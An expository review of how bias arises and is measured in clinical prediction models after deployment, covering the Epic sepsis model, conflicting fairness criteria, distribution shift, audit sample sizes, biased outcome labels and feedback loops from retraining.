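# Correcting bias in clinical machine learning models after deployment

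## Clinical models in use and the biases that appear there

A clinical machine learning model uses patterns in the records of earlier patients to estimate something about a current patient, such as the chance of sepsis in the next few hours or of a tumour in a scan. Developers fit the model to stored records with known answers and test it on other records of the same kind. Deployment is the period in which the model's output reaches people who make decisions about real patients. Bias is a systematic difference between patient groups in the model's errors, or in the benefit those groups get from its use. Some biases are discovered only during deployment, and the hospital then has to correct a model its staff already rely on or switch it off.

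Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals and found that 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 57% had checked all or most of their models for bias, 17% had checked only some or a few, and 21% said they did not know.

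### From the record to the outcome

When a sixty-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever, her doctors want to know early whether she is developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Whether a model scores her risk depends on which hospital she goes to. Chang and colleagues found predictive AI in 86% of hospitals that belonged to a multi-hospital system and in 37% of independent ones. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in the most deprived areas were six percentage points less likely to have it, after adjusting for other differences. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), whose glossary later papers borrow, calls this kind of disadvantage privilege bias.

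By August 2025, 731 hospitals used version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the leading US vendor of electronic health records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, using data from after the model's launch there.

The model computes its score from the vital signs and laboratory results that staff enter for a patient. If those entries are less reliable for one group, the score is also less reliable for that group. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, have errors that differ by race, and *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites work by Sjoding and colleagues that links those errors to a higher risk of death. Missing entries also make scores less reliable. Rajkomar and colleagues point to patients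 in contact isolation, whose vital signs nurses take less often, and to groups whose fragmented care leaves gaps in the data.

Every 15 minutes, Epic's sepsis model turns a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100. If the training records held few patients from a particular group, the score may separate the sick from the well less reliably in that group. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues disregarded first-hour scores for patients who had no blood count yet, because those scores vary widely. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases from the evaluation, depending on the health system. A group that waits longer for blood tests would presumably also wait longer for a usable score.

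The model flags a patient when the score rises above a set threshold. To flag 60% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. A single threshold can also catch a larger share of the sick patients in one group than in another within the same hospital. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, which tested another Epic score in eight Midwestern hospitals, found large trade-offs between catching more patients and raising fewer false alarms. It also found that performance varied between some demographic groups.

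The flag then has to reach someone as an alert. Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, studied 2.8 million primary-care alerts in a New York health system. The alerts came from decision-support software in general, not only from machine learning. Relative to preventive-care alerts, medication alerts were less than half as likely for Black as for white patients, even after adjustment for other illnesses and type of visit. Some of this difference may reflect which medications the patients were taking.

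In the New York data, clinicians acted on 14.65% of alerts. After adjustment for the specific alert and provider, the patient's race made no significant difference to whether they acted. In a separate analysis that held the type of alert constant, they were slightly less likely to act on alerts for women. Clinicians can therefore respond to the same alert in the same way for every patient and still pass on an inequality in which patients get which alerts.

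The model is judged against the record of what later happened to the patient. Following a standard clinical definition, Wong and colleagues counted a case of sepsis only if organ function had worsened and clinicians had both taken a culture and given antibiotics. This excludes patients whose infections nobody suspected, so if the model also fails to flag them, the misses are not counted as errors. If clinicians overlook infections more often in one group, the model will look better in that group than it is.

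*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes model fairness, which is similar performance across groups, from outcome fairness, which concerns the groups' health where clinicians use the model. The two can differ because extra vigilance by staff can make up for a model's misses, and an accurate prediction can lead to a treatment that works less well in one group.

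### Measuring a difference between groups

Suppose the hospital compares 1,000 patients from each of two groups. The counts are invented, but the sensitivity and the share of false alarms in group 1 are close to what Wong and colleagues found at some sites.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Sepsis, not flagged | 40 | 45 |
| No sepsis, flagged | 140 | 70 |
| No sepsis, not flagged | 760 | 855 |
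| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 15.6% | 7.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. It flags 60 of 100 such patients in group 1 and 30 of 75 in group 2, and the rest are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, which is 140 of 900 in group 1 and 70 of 925 in group 2. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is 30% in both groups.

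A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed rates, so about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the event. If the model assigns a 30% risk to every flagged patient and a 5% risk to everyone else, it is perfectly calibrated in both groups, because sepsis develops in 5% of the unflagged patients in each group (40 of 800 in group 1 and 45 of 900 in group 2).

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in one such measure, and zero means parity. The gap in sensitivity here is 20 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined two criteria that recur throughout the clinical literature. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in every group. Write Y = 1 for a patient with the condition, Ŷ = 1 for a flag and G for the group; then

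Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 2).

Equalized odds requires this equation and the same equation with Y = 0, so that false positive rates also match. The model in the table fails both criteria, although its alerts are equally reliable in the two groups and its risk estimates are exactly right. It fails because group 2 has fewer high-risk patients, so more of its cases come from the large pool of people at 5% risk, who are below the threshold.

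*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reports generally good calibration in each racial group for a model that predicts admission from the emergency department. However, the model's sensitivity was 0.65 for white patients, 0.54 for Black patients and 0.49 for Hispanic patients. False positive rates followed the same order, at about 17%, 11% and 10%. When the researchers added race to the inputs, sensitivity fell by about ten percentage points for Black and for Hispanic patients, but overall accuracy stayed at 0.7675, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop.

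Which performance gap between patient groups matters depends on what an alert leads to. Rajkomar and colleagues want equal sensitivity for a model that calls a rapid response team, because a missed patient loses the chance of early help. They would look at false positives where a flag can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and at positive predictive value where clinicians might learn to ignore alerts about one group. Hoche and colleagues point out that no model can satisfy all the usual fairness criteria at once. Even when developers are careful, a model will therefore usually still have a disparity by at least one measure at launch.

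Some papers use the names of these criteria for other properties. The survey *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2022) equates equal opportunity with parity of positive predictive value, but the table shows a case where one holds without the other. Hoche and colleagues list equalized odds as equal AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Equal AUROC is a different property, and it does not depend on the threshold the hospital has set.

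### Three ways a bias can emerge after launch

A bias that appears in use may have been present from the start but unmeasured. The best-known example is the cost-based care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Published studies often omit equity analysis. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review by Ingraham and colleagues in which only 5 of 84 studies of surgical decision support reported any. An audit can also use measures that don't reveal a bias. Wong and colleagues reported the sepsis rate, typical scores and AUROC for each group by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but none of these shows how many patients with sepsis the model's threshold misses in each group.

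Small samples can also hide gaps between groups. *P-WIN deployment*, which studies a model in live use in a paediatric intensive care unit, calls the model fair across demographic groups because no difference reached statistical significance. Sensitivity was 0.83 for white patients and 0.57 for Black patients (P = .07), and the confidence interval for Black patients ran from 0.33 to 0.81. With so few children, the 26-point gap may be real or due to chance, so the result doesn't seem to justify calling the model fair.

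In other cases the data change. Training-serving skew is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. New equipment can cause it. Feng and colleagues mention that radiation doses alter the noise in X-ray images and that laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. New diagnosis codes can also cause it, as when the International Classification of Diseases moved from its eighth to its ninth edition. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) cites models that performed worse when researchers tested them on data from a new record system in the same hospital.

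Often the patients differ from those the model was trained on. Feng and colleagues note that one celebrated model for finding cancer in lymph nodes was trained on a dataset that came entirely from the Netherlands. They also say that the Epic Sepsis Model was discontinued because of changes in the patient population during COVID-19. The discontinuation can't have been universal, since Wong and colleagues count more than 100 organisations that still used the original version in 2025.

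Skew becomes a bias between groups when it affects some groups more than others. A scanner that degrades everyone's images equally may harm everyone equally. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how uneven effects can arise when imaging devices and populations both differ systematically between places. A model that developers fitted to one manufacturer's scanners may then fail mostly in patients whose hospitals bought another's. Researchers call a change over time in a deployed model's fairness gap "fairness drift", and they have traced it in surgery on US veterans.

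Finally, the way people use a model can create a bias that its predictions alone would not. Feng and colleagues call this interaction bias and class it, with training-serving skew, as one of two deployment biases. One of the two forms they describe is automation bias, which is following a model's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Rajkomar and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an intensive-care warning system that misses more African American patients because its training data included too few of them. A team that has come to rely on the alerts and is unaware of this gap may overlook those patients.

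Informed mistrust is distrust of a model among patients whose group has been treated badly in medical care. These patients may withhold information or avoid clinicians who use the model, which can harm them even when the model works well for them. Rajkomar and colleagues describe a counterpart among clinicians, called dismissal bias, which the survey leaves out. After enough false alarms about one group, staff stop paying attention to alerts about that group.

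A model's output also changes care, which creates a feedback loop by changing the data later used to evaluate or retrain the model. When a clinician accepts a wrong recommendation, the record shows that the treatment matched the recommendation, and a model trained on that record will repeat the mistake. Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim (2021), in *Mitigating bias in machine learning for medicine*, want hospitals to keep monitoring who the patients are, their underlying risk, and how well the model performs in each subgroup. They expect this to expose feedback loops and changes in the population, though the sepsis definition shows that a record can hide the errors that monitoring is meant to find.

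### Remedies, and what kind of evidence supports them

Feng and colleagues describe three remedies for a model already in use. Decision explanation, intended for interaction bias, shows why the model gave its output so that users can judge when to trust it. Model adjustment, intended for training-serving skew, changes the model's parameters. Feng and colleagues mean fine-tuning only part of the model, such as the last few layers of a neural network, because retraining all of it can be expensive or impossible. The term can also cover full retraining, which Chen and colleagues would consider when a shift in the data has made a model perform worse. Outcome adjustment changes the scores or thresholds but not the model. Feng and colleagues do not tie it to a single cause, and it suits gaps in the predictions from any source, including training-serving skew.

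A remedy for one bias can make another worse. A lower threshold for group 2 would catch some of its 45 missed patients but also raise more false alarms about that group. Rajkomar and colleagues warn that this can lead clinicians to discount the alerts. A hospital might therefore close the gap in sensitivity but have staff who respond differently to alerts about each group.

Mathematical results on bias and its correction establish what must or cannot happen under stated assumptions, but not whether a given hospital meets them. Simulations can run years of feedback with the truth known throughout, but only for simulated patients. Replaying stored hospital records shows how much a correction would have changed a model's errors in real patients, but not how clinicians would have responded to the changed alerts. Much of the evidence goes no further than this. In *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare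 Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) graded 16 studies of bias mitigation published between 2018 and 2024. They judged 11 to be preliminary technical evidence and 5 to be clinical validation. None reached their top grade, which requires a test in an actual clinical workflow.

Experiments with clinicians and patients show how people respond to a prediction or an explanation, though they may respond differently on a busy ward than in a test case. Audits of deployed systems examine the gap between patient groups in practice, where it does harm. They provide weaker evidence on whether a correction closed the gap, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the correction from that of other changes in the hospital over the same period. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* stresses this limit.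 Randomised trials can separate these effects if they enrol enough patients from the smaller group to detect a difference.

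## Mathematical results: why a model that is fair at launch need not be fair in use

Careful developers can prevent some gaps like the one in the sepsis table, but not all. Fairness criteria conflict whenever a condition is more common in one group, so some difference has to remain. A gap that developers closed can reopen when the patient population changes. A test before launch can also miss a gap because a group is too small or the recorded outcomes are wrong.

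### Criteria that conflict

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines three requirements that a fair risk score might have to meet. The score should be calibrated in each group. The average score of patients who have the condition should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of patients who don't have it. The paper proves that a score can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in the two groups.

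The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the share of a group that has the condition, x the average score of those patients, and y the average score of everyone else in the group. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group equals p:

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, and therefore y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left-hand side of the second equation is the same, so p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. The same limit applies to scores from any source, including a doctor's own estimates.

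*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found the corresponding conflict for yes-or-no flags. It studied a dispute about COMPAS, a US score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists had shown that among people who did not reoffend, the score labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The vendor replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and because these rates differed, a label that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce some imbalance in errors.

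The same relation holds in a hospital. Take N patients, of whom a share p has the condition. The model correctly flags sensitivity × p × N of them. If a share PPV (the positive predictive value) of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p) × N patients without the condition gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

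Suppose a condition affects 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2, and the model has a PPV of 50% and a sensitivity of 80% in both. Among 1,000 patients in group 1, it flags 160 of the 200 who have the condition and 160 of the 800 who don't, a false positive rate of 20%. Among 1,000 patients in group 2, it flags 80 of the 100 who have the condition and 80 of the 900 who don't, a false positive rate of 8.9%. If developers lowered group 1's false positive rate to 8.9% without losing sensitivity, its PPV would rise to 69%, while group 2's would remain 50%.

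The conflict is small when the condition is about equally common in the groups or when most alerts are correct, but neither is true of many early-warning scores. With a PPV of 80% in the same example, the false positive rates are 5% and 2.2%, a difference many hospitals would accept. With a PPV of 30%, as in the sepsis table, the rates are 47% and 21%.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that the conflict between fairness criteria is often small enough to ignore. When groups were allowed to differ by up to five percentage points in sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV, many combinations of error rates satisfied all three criteria, as long as prevalence differed by less than 20 points. Results on real datasets were mixed. In records of 520 patients from Bangladesh, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had early-stage diabetes, and the criteria were compatible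 only if a model flagged between 5% and 10% of patients. On one Ukrainian school examination, the outcome applied to 4% of female and 11% of male students, and the criteria were incompatible however many students a model flagged, even though the two rates differed by much less than 20 points.

Bell and colleagues also used the known outcomes to choose whom to flag. They showed that a fair list of people often exists, but not that a model could find it from what doctors know beforehand.

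Developers can calculate all of this before launch, so the conflict explains why some gap remains but not why a gap would surprise them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model, which extracts everything the inputs contain about the outcome, will generally perform unequally when the groups differ in health. A gap in sensitivity found in an audit is therefore weak evidence on its own that developers built the model badly, though the harm to the patients it misses is the same whatever the cause.

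### Changes in the data after launch

Suppose the hospital chooses equal sensitivity as its goal and achieves it at launch, when both groups have the mix of risks shown for group 1 in the sepsis table. A year later, the hospital has begun to admit milder cases from group 2, which now has the mix shown for group 2 in the table. Sensitivity in group 2 has dropped from 60% to 40%, although nobody has changed the model and every risk estimate is still correct.

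A change in prevalence can have the opposite effect. A model that detects pneumonia on X-rays might have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. If pneumonia becomes rarer in one group but looks the same on the image, neither rate changes, so the model still satisfies equalized odds. But if prevalence in that group falls from 20% to 10%, the share of alerts that are correct drops from 50% to 31%, and the predicted risks for that group are now too high.

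van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, traces the difference to the direction of cause and effect. A prognostic model predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. When the mix of patients changes, the risk that goes with a given age and cholesterol level can stay the same, so calibration survives and sensitivity may not. A diagnostic model infers a cause from its effects, such as a current heart attack from chest pain. There the symptoms of the disease stay the same when its frequency changes, so sensitivity survives and calibration does not. In a registry of cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam found that the discrimination of prognostic models (how well they separate patients with and without the outcome) did vary more when other researchers retested them. The comparison is lopsided,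 since only 16 of the 1,170 retests were of diagnostic models.

The link between features and outcome can also change. If a new treatment protects patients with a certain blood result, that result indicates less risk than it did in the training data. Calibration and sensitivity can then both get worse, and by different amounts in each group if one group gets the treatment sooner.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, devised a way to find out which of these changes has occurred. They draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, that connects a patient's demographic group A, the outcome Y and the model's inputs X. They then add a variable S for the setting, which is 0 where developers trained the model and 1 where a hospital uses it. An arrow from S to another variable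 means that the variable behaves differently in the two settings even among patients for whom its causes are the same. The equalized-odds gap carries over unchanged if

P(X | Y, A, S = 0) = P(X | Y, A, S = 1),

which means that patients from the same group with the same true outcome look alike to the model in both settings. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are shares of exactly these patients, so they can't move if this holds.

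To test for an arrow from the setting to a variable, Schrouff and colleagues reweight the patients until the variable's causes match across the two settings, then check whether the variable's average still differs. They tried the method on changes they had made themselves. When they removed some of the younger acne patients from a dataset, the method correctly identified age and diagnosis as altered and the images as unaltered.

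They then applied it to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, trained on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. On new US cases, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points, with accuracy at 82% for adults under 30 and 69% for those aged 65 and over. The tests indicated that the setting directly affected every variable in the graph. The Colombian patients were older, how common some conditions were differed even among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed even for the same condition. Adding cases from Australia and New Zealand roughly doubled the training set, but the age gap in Colombia was still 11.4 points.

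Unlike some other gaps, the one between skin-type groups did not widen. It was 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia, although the group with the darkest skin had only 53 US cases and 131 Colombian ones.

The second test used intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 17,641 patients in general units to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, so monitoring only the size of the gap would have shown no change. But the groups had switched order, and patients aged 45 to 64, who were among the worse served in the general units, were among the better served in the cardiac units.

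Schrouff and colleagues also adjusted the model's output to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units, which reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8. The same adjustment made the model less fair in the cardiac units, where the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points and the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16.

A shift is compound when the setting affects several variables at once. This is to be expected in hospitals, where one unrecorded cause often affects many variables. The model for intensive care had no access to the reason for admission, which influences who the patients are, what other illnesses they have and which drugs they receive. A new scanner changes the images, and if it reaches wealthier areas first, it also changes whose images the model receives and how ill those patients are. Most methods that guarantee fairness after a shift assume that only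 one thing changes. For instance, a model that was fair at launch can stay fair when only the proportions of the demographic groups change.

Both tests compare places rather than years, and the conclusions depend on causal graphs that the researchers drew themselves. An arrow may also be missing only because there were too few patients to detect it.

### How many patients a test needs

A hospital could respond by testing the model on its own patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for how many it needs. For two groups of equal size with sensitivities s₁ and s₂, the number of patients with the outcome in each group is

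n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For sensitivities of 80% and 75%, n is 7.85 × 0.3475/0.0025, or about 1,090.

Only patients who have the outcome count towards sensitivity, so if it occurs in 1% of patients, the hospital needs about 109,000 patients in each group. The total of 218,000 is close to the number of encounters that Wong and colleagues collected from four health systems to test the Epic sepsis score. A hospital that treats 20,000 patients a year from the smaller group would see 200 cases a year and need more than five years, by which time its patients may have changed. Biases surface late partly because the evidence accumulates only as the model runs.

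Larger gaps take far fewer cases to detect. A difference between 80% and 70% takes about 290 cases in each group, and the 26-point difference in the paediatric intensive care study would have taken about 45. A very large comparison group also helps, because its sensitivity can be estimated almost exactly. The smaller group then needs about 590 cases to reveal the five-point gap.

Riley notes in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many tests of models on new data are too small to give reliable answers. A common rule of thumb is to include 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, but *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that even 200 of each can give imprecise estimates. If a hospital had 100 patients with the outcome in each of two patient groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in sensitivity only if the gap was as large as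 80% versus about 62%.

The problem grows quickly when auditors combine attributes. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 groups, and adding three types of insurance makes 120. With 120 tests at the 5% level, about six will show a gap by chance even if the model treats everyone alike. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With this correction, the number of cases needed for 120 comparisons between equal groups rises from 1,090 to about 2,660.

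Testing only the broad groups does not solve the problem. An earlier version of Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) notes that error rates can balance overall and still differ within finer categories. Bell and colleagues add that prevalence usually differs more between combined groups, which makes it harder to satisfy several fairness criteria at once.

Small groups can also make a gap in performance look larger than it is. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares how well two types of model perform within each subgroup of patients. The largest estimated difference occurred in a subgroup with substantial statistical uncertainty, and in simulations the usual error rates were unreliable for subgroups with fewer than about 200 members. An auditor who investigates the largest gap first may therefore be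 investigating random variation.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on simulated patients with 16 diseases, whom they grouped in 15 ways. How often a grouping produced a significant result correlated more strongly with the size of its gap relative to the smallest gap the test could detect (rank correlation 0.78) than with the size of the gap itself (0.56). They warn that a clean audit has at least three possible explanations, which the printed result does not distinguish: there is no disparity, the test examined the wrong features, or the group was too small.

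Hospitals can reduce the problem of small samples by pooling their data, but a gap at one hospital may disappear in the pooled average.

### Errors in the recorded outcome

Data from more patients doesn't help if the recorded outcome is itself biased. Suppose 100 patients in each group have a disease, and clinicians diagnose 90 of them in group 1 but only 60 in group 2. A model that flags 80% of the diagnosed patients in both groups passes the test for equal opportunity. If it flags only 20% of the undiagnosed patients, who presumably look less like typical cases, it finds 74 of the 100 patients with the disease in group 1 and 56 in group 2. The measured gap is zero, but the true gap is 18 percentage points. The eight undiagnosed patients the model finds in group 2 also count as false alarms, so an effort to reduce false alarms would penalise the model for correctly flagging them.

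Although these numbers are invented, the pattern is familiar. Roy and colleagues summarise a case that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, in which an algorithm used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others who were just as ill, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. This bias did not show in its overall performance figures. Feng and colleagues describe a similar risk for referrals. If doctors have referred too few African American women for a procedure, a model that predicts referrals correctly will underestimate how many of these women need it.

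Pfohl and colleagues explain that when the bias lies in how people chose, measured or collected the data, a model that fits the record accurately is systematically wrong about the patients. No statistical test on the same data can detect this error unless someone already knows what form the bias takes. Singh and colleagues raise a related problem for audits, whose outcome labels may not follow the definition the hospital uses.

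Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic designed to determine whether a disparity comes from the model's inputs or from faulty labels. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly when they specified which inputs were stand-ins for group membership. When they specified the wrong inputs, it detected none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and gave no warning that it had failed.

An independent second measurement can reveal a biased label. In the Australian skin data, biopsies had confirmed some of the diagnoses, whereas the labels in the US data were clinicians' opinions. Such checks cost money and can harm patients, so hospitals tend to have them only for people whom a doctor already suspected of being ill, and bias in whom doctors suspect can then bias these data too.

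### What developers can fix beforehand

Much of this bias may be avoidable. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, recommend that developers look for the causes of a disparity in every choice they made, starting with the prediction target, and change the choices responsible instead of adjusting the model's output. This approach suits the cost example, where predicting illness directly would remove the main fault before any patient is affected. Changes to training can also help. Yang and Meliou (2023), in *Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift*, improved fairness on seven real datasets by reweighting the training records or fitting separate models to different groups.

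Black and colleagues concede that finding the cause is hard in practice. They gave 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, a lecture on how design choices lead to harm, then asked them to explain known cases. One team blamed a disparity against Black families in child-welfare scores on the tool's having only three racial categories, which would not produce that disparity. Black and colleagues report the same difficulty among practitioners. They also describe an inquiry into a US lender's credit model, where investigators searched combinations of inputs for a less discriminatory version. The investigators found one, but the lender had updated its model before they finished.

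Fixes made before deployment also depend on later data resembling the training data. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows that training methods which enforce fairness lose their guarantee when the correlation between group and outcome changes. Resampling the training data to match the expected correlation improved both fairness and accuracy, even when the estimate of that correlation was somewhat off. This resampling requires a small sample of outcomes from the site where the model will be used, which a hospital may not have until the model has been running for a while.

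The theorems show that fairness at launch does not guarantee fairness in use, but they do not prevent a hospital from equalising the one error rate that matters most for a given decision, keeping the other gaps small, and correcting the model again when its patients change. They also do not imply that every shift does serious damage. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derived upper limits on how unfair a model can become if the data shift by no more than a stated amount, and could estimate such limits on real data even where their assumptions held only roughly. To use these limits, a hospital has to judge in advance how far its data will shift, which is harder when the model's own alerts change the care recorded in the data.

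## Simulations: models that change the data used to judge them

When a model's flag prompts a clinician to treat a patient and the treatment prevents the predicted event, the record shows a flag and no event, just as it would after a false alarm. An auditor who compares flags with recorded outcomes will count this flag as an error, and a developer who retrains the model on such records will train it to predict low risk for similar patients.

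### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 40% of them would have the event without treatment. Treatment halves the risk to 20%. Clinicians act on 90% of alerts in group A but only 50% in group B, perhaps because group B's wards have fewer staff. The event rates in the record are then

group A: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%

group B: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%.

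The model was equally accurate in both groups, and its alerts prevented 180 events in group A and 100 in group B. Positive predictive value therefore appears to be 22% in group A and 30% in group B, so the alerts look less reliable in the group that benefited more. Sensitivity is distorted too. If another 100 events occur among unflagged patients in each group, sensitivity without treatment would be 80% (400 of 500) in both, but sensitivity calculated from the record is 69% (220 of 320) in group A and 75% (300 of 400) in group B.

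Recalibration, which adjusts scores to match observed event rates, would turn this false gap into a real one. Flagged patients in group A would get a score of 22% and those in group B 30%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 25%, alerts for these group A patients would stop. Unless clinicians treated them anyway, their event rate would return to 40%, or 180 more events per 1,000 of these patients. The next recalibration would then raise their scores to 40%, and the alerts would resume. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in general terms. A score that drives treatment becomes one of the causes of the outcome, which leads to miscalibration when developers update the score.

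The raw event rates do correctly show that flagged patients in group B fare worse. The clinicians' response causes this difference, so changing the model's scores would not address it. One expert, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre on a 2025 study of accurate predictions that lead to worse outcomes, wanted hospitals to judge such tools by patients' overall health. By that standard, the model in the example helped both groups, but it helped group A more.

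### What happens when developers keep retraining

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this loop with the records of 130,000 patients from a Boston hospital and a New York hospital system. They split the Boston intensive-care admissions into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. In each period they assumed staff were using the latest version, changed a share of correctly predicted deaths to survivals, and retrained the model on the altered records. After every update they reset the threshold so the model flagged 90% of recorded deaths.

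When only 5% of correct predictions prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity (the share of survivors whom the model does not flag) from 0.44 to 0.27. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 when 5% of correct predictions prevented a death, and 0.41 when 50% did. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the recalibrated model does in the worked example.

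Prevented deaths may not explain all of the decline at 5%. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome from survival to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared. If 10% of patients die and specificity is 0.6, that adds about five deaths per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the model prevents. The patients whose outcomes were changed looked healthy, so the threshold has to drop a long way to keep catching 90% of deaths. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect, but their main figures combine the effects of neglect and prevented deaths.

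The simulation included two fixes: adding an input that marks patients whose predictions staff had acted on, and removing those patients from the training data. Neither fully restored specificity. Removal could also unbalance the training data between groups, which the simulation did not track. In the worked example, it would discard 900 of the 1,000 flagged patients in group A and 500 in group B, so the new model would learn about high-risk patients mostly from group B.

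One model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a New York hospital that first used a model to predict acute kidney injury and then developed one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When half of the first model's correct predictions led to an injury being prevented, 185 of these patients survived instead. The second model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Diagnostic models don't directly change the outcomes they predict, because treatment can't change what a patient already had. They can still affect later prognostic models if they lead staff to treat the sickest patients first.

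In the last scenario, both models ran at once, and any action on one prediction invalidated the other. When staff acted on 10% of correct predictions, fewer than 1% of each model's 23,053 predictions became invalid. When they acted on 75%, a quarter of the kidney predictions and 30% of the death predictions became invalid. The result depends heavily on the rule that every action invalidates the other prediction. In practice, the effect of an action may vary. A change of antibiotic, for example, may alter a patient's risk of kidney injury a great deal or hardly at all.

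### When a wrong prediction makes itself true

A wrong prediction can also cause the predicted outcome. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, considered a case in which an intensive-care model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. Clinicians believe the prediction and give palliative care instead of treatment. The patient dies, so the prediction looks correct in the record.

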